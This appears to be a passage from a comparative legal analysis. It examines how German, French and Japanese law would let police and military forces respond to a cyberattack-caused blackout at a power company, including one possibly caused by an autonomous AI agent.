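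The draft assumed a human attacker. It defined the danger as the risk of one of seven computer crimes, such as unauthorised access or sabotage, and an AI agent acting on its own might not be able to commit a crime. The police could argue that German law on preventing danger usually depends on the harmful act rather than anyone's guilt. They would probably win, but a short amendment covering software acting without human direction would remove the doubt.

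The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency, could help an important company in a serious incident if the company asked, without charging for the first emergency measures on site. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police had to give the armed forces relevant information if there were concrete signs that an attack affected defence. The federal government estimated that the three civilian agencies would need 375 more staff, so it planned to expand civilian capacity before relying on soldiers.

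Critics object to the division of work and the risk to bystanders. The police union GdP (2026) warned that it would often be unclear whether the Federal Police, the BKA or the state police had jurisdiction, because attacks seldom have an obvious location. The detectives' association BDK (2025) supported stronger federal powers but said they would remain piecemeal without a constitutional amendment. The industry group Bitkom thought police might hit bystanders because attackers plant false clues.

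Bitkom's worry is more serious when the police want to delete data on a hospital's hacked server than when they ask an internet company to block one address for an hour. The draft required the police to limit changes to data involved in the attack where possible, and to reverse those changes afterwards unless that would defeat the purpose. For servers abroad, the Bundestag's research service has also examined the Basic Law's ban on acts that disturb peaceful relations between nations. That ban covers acts intended to disturb the peace, so a careful attempt to stop a blackout would probably not break it.

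### How French troops come in

The French Defence Code prohibits any armed force from acting inside the country for civil defence or civil security without a lawful requisition. A requisition is a formal request from a civilian authority, usually the prefect, who represents the national government in a local area. The prefect sets the objective and the officers decide how to achieve it, so the troops remain under military command.

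Government instructions allow a requisition when civilian means are absent, insufficient, unsuitable or unavailable, regardless of who caused the emergency. In the power-company case, the prefect could ask for military generators if the civilian ones had run out. A request for military network specialists would be harder to justify while the national cyber agency still had staff free, but would become reasonable if the agent spread to ten utilities.

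France has also used troops at home for long periods. After the terrorist attacks of January 2015, it put about 10,000 soldiers on patrol under Operation Sentinelle. They supported the police but did not take over criminal investigations. But France's gendarmes are military personnel whose everyday job is policing. They work under the interior minister and have their own cybercrime investigators, so a member of the armed forces might well come to the utility to collect evidence without any requisition.

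### The state of siege

A state of siege goes much further than a requisition. The cabinet can declare one if there is imminent danger from a foreign war or armed insurrection. Civilian powers over policing and public order then pass to the military, which can search homes by day or night and ban meetings and publications it considers a threat to order. Parliament must approve any extension beyond 12 days. No government has declared a state of siege since the present constitution took effect in 1958.

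A blackout of unknown cause would not qualify. Even proof that a foreign state had sent the agent might not be enough, because one act of sabotage is not necessarily a war. The government could more plausibly declare a state of emergency under a 1955 law, which covers serious threats to public order and events that amount to a "public calamity". This would give prefects and the interior minister extra powers while leaving civilians in charge. France used this law from 2015 to 2017.

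### Why ANSSI is separate from the military

The French cyber agency, ANSSI, protects government networks and helps essential companies. It reports to the prime minister through the secretariat for defence and national security. A separate military headquarters, COMCYBER, defends the armed forces' networks and carries out military cyber operations under the chief of the defence staff. Unlike the British National Cyber Security Centre, ANSSI is not part of an intelligence agency, which may make companies more willing to call it.

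The separation leaves ANSSI dependent on other agencies for secret intelligence. C4, a coordination centre for cyber crises, brings ANSSI together with the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the defence procurement agency and COMCYBER. They compare evidence and prepare options for ministers.

ANSSI's work at the TV network TV5Monde shows that a civilian responder can be useful before anyone knows the cause. In April 2015, intruders took the network's channels off the air and posted messages in the name of a group linked to Islamic State. ANSSI sent specialists to help restore the systems. Within about two months, investigators suspected Russian hackers instead, and in April 2025 the French government formally blamed Russian military intelligence.

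Since 2013, the French Defence Code has also let state services enter the machines behind a cyberattack to understand the attack and neutralise its effects, under conditions set by the prime minister. The attack must target a system that matters to the country's security, economic strength or ability to survive. The text does not require a foreign attacker or a judge's approval, and it does not exclude military services.

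This is the broadest of the three countries' powers in an incident of unknown cause. Lawyers could dispute whether an undirected AI agent carries out an "attack", but the agent's actions on the network would look the same either way. The prime minister can also order operators of vital services to take protective measures in a major cyber crisis. Ordering a utility to disconnect a substation would be simpler than having the military enter its network.

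### Japan's constitution and the Self-Defense Forces

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and says the country will never maintain armed forces. Governments have long argued that this still permits the minimum force needed for self-defence, and Japan created its Self-Defense Forces (SDF) on that basis in 1954. The SDF can act at home through several routes:

| Route | When it applies | Who starts it |
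|---|---|---|
| Defence operation | An armed attack on Japan, or in some cases on a close partner | The prime minister, with parliament's approval |
| Public security operation | A threat to order that the police cannot handle | The prime minister or, at a governor's request, a more limited version |
| Disaster relief | A disaster that threatens life or property | Usually a governor's request |

Japan often sends troops for disaster relief, including about 100,000 after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but no Japanese government has ever ordered a public security operation. In the blackout, a governor could probably get water and generators through disaster relief, but the rules for it were not written for technicians who enter a company's computers.

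The other constitutional limit is Article 21, which forbids the state from violating the secrecy of communications. Japanese officials have traditionally applied this to details such as who contacted whom, as well as to the contents of messages. The government therefore had little power to monitor internet traffic for signs of an attack and relied heavily on warnings from companies and allies.

### The Active Cyber Defense laws

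Japan's parliament passed two laws on 16 May 2025 that the government calls Active Cyber Defense. Operators of essential infrastructure, including electricity companies, must report intrusions and tell the government about important equipment. The laws also let the government collect traffic and disable servers.

Without users' consent, the government can collect messages entering Japan, leaving it, or passing through it between two foreign places. It may not collect traffic that begins and ends in Japan. Computers must automatically pick out technical details connected with attacks, such as network addresses, times and commands, and discard the rest. Officials may not read the text of an email.

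In the power-company case, this would let officials see the agent's commands arriving from the rival state's servers. But if the agent rented a machine in Osaka and attacked a utility in Nagoya from there, its traffic would be purely domestic. Officials could no longer see it, and the utility would have to tell them what was happening. Excluding domestic traffic protects ordinary conversations, but an AI agent could move to a domestic machine in seconds, even without meaning to evade anyone.

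Specially designated police officers can order the operator of a dangerous server to stop the harm, or enter the server and disable it themselves. They must find that waiting could lead to serious harm to people or property. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. The police do not have to show that a foreign government is responsible, so they could act while the cause of the blackout was still unknown.

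The SDF have a narrower power. The prime minister can order them to disable a server if:

- the attack threatens important computers and appears to be a particularly organised and planned act by someone outside Japan;
- the SDF have skills or information that the response needs; and
- the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, asks for their help or agrees to it.

The SDF would then work alongside the police. The SDF also have a separate power to protect their own computers and those of American forces in Japan. If the agent had no human operator, the first condition would be very hard to meet, because the law requires an organised act by a person or group abroad. Traffic from a foreign server would be some evidence of such an act, but it could easily mislead, as the earlier false alarms showed.

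In Japan, an independent commission must approve the collection of traffic without consent. It must also normally approve each plan to disable a server in advance, but if there is no time, officials can act first and report afterwards. Parliament must approve the commission's members and receives its reports. The government argues that disabling a server is closer to policing than to war, so it does not breach Article 9 of the constitution. That is plausible for switching off one machine, but a military operation that caused a blackout abroad would be much harder to describe as police work.

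The laws take effect in stages. The government opened its new National Cybersecurity Office in July 2025. The duty to report intrusions and the powers to disable servers had to start by late November 2026, 18 months after the laws were published. The main powers to collect communications data must start by November 2027. So in December 2026, Japanese police could disable a dangerous server but might still need a company or an ally to tell them where it was.

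### One question in three countries

The table applies the rules to the first hours of the power-company case, when the utility wants help and the cause is still unknown.

| | Germany | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the military act on the private network? | Yes, to give technical help with consent | Yes, if civilian means fall short | Probably not, beyond relief work around the blackout |
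| Trigger | A public authority needs help | Civilian means are absent, insufficient, unsuitable or unavailable | Disaster for relief; an organised act from abroad for disabling servers |
| Approval | The defence ministry for technical help; the whole cabinet for a deployment across states | A prefect's requisition; rules set by the prime minister for entering attacking machines | A governor's request for relief; the prime minister's order for disabling servers |
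| Permitted acts | Repair and advice, without coercion | The requisitioned task; entering attacking machines if the prime minister's rules allow it | Generators, water and transport; no disabling of servers on this evidence |
| Review | Courts; the Bundesrat can end a deployment across states | Mainly administrative courts, afterwards | The independent commission for disabling servers, normally beforehand |

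Germany and France would let military technicians start work before investigators had established the cause, but would expect civilians to try first. In Germany, the legal difficulty begins when troops want to act on a computer without its owner's consent. France is more flexible, but fewer outsiders check the decision before it takes effect. The prime minister could authorise an intrusion into the wrong company's computer, and the company might not find out until the damage was done.

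Japan's rule gives the strongest protection against treating a domestic accident as a foreign attack, but it could also delay military help in a real foreign attack. If a rival state's hackers ran the agent from rented machines inside Japan, the first evidence would point to a domestic incident. The police would have to deal with the agent alone until someone found the foreign connection, even if SDF members already recognised the hackers' tools.
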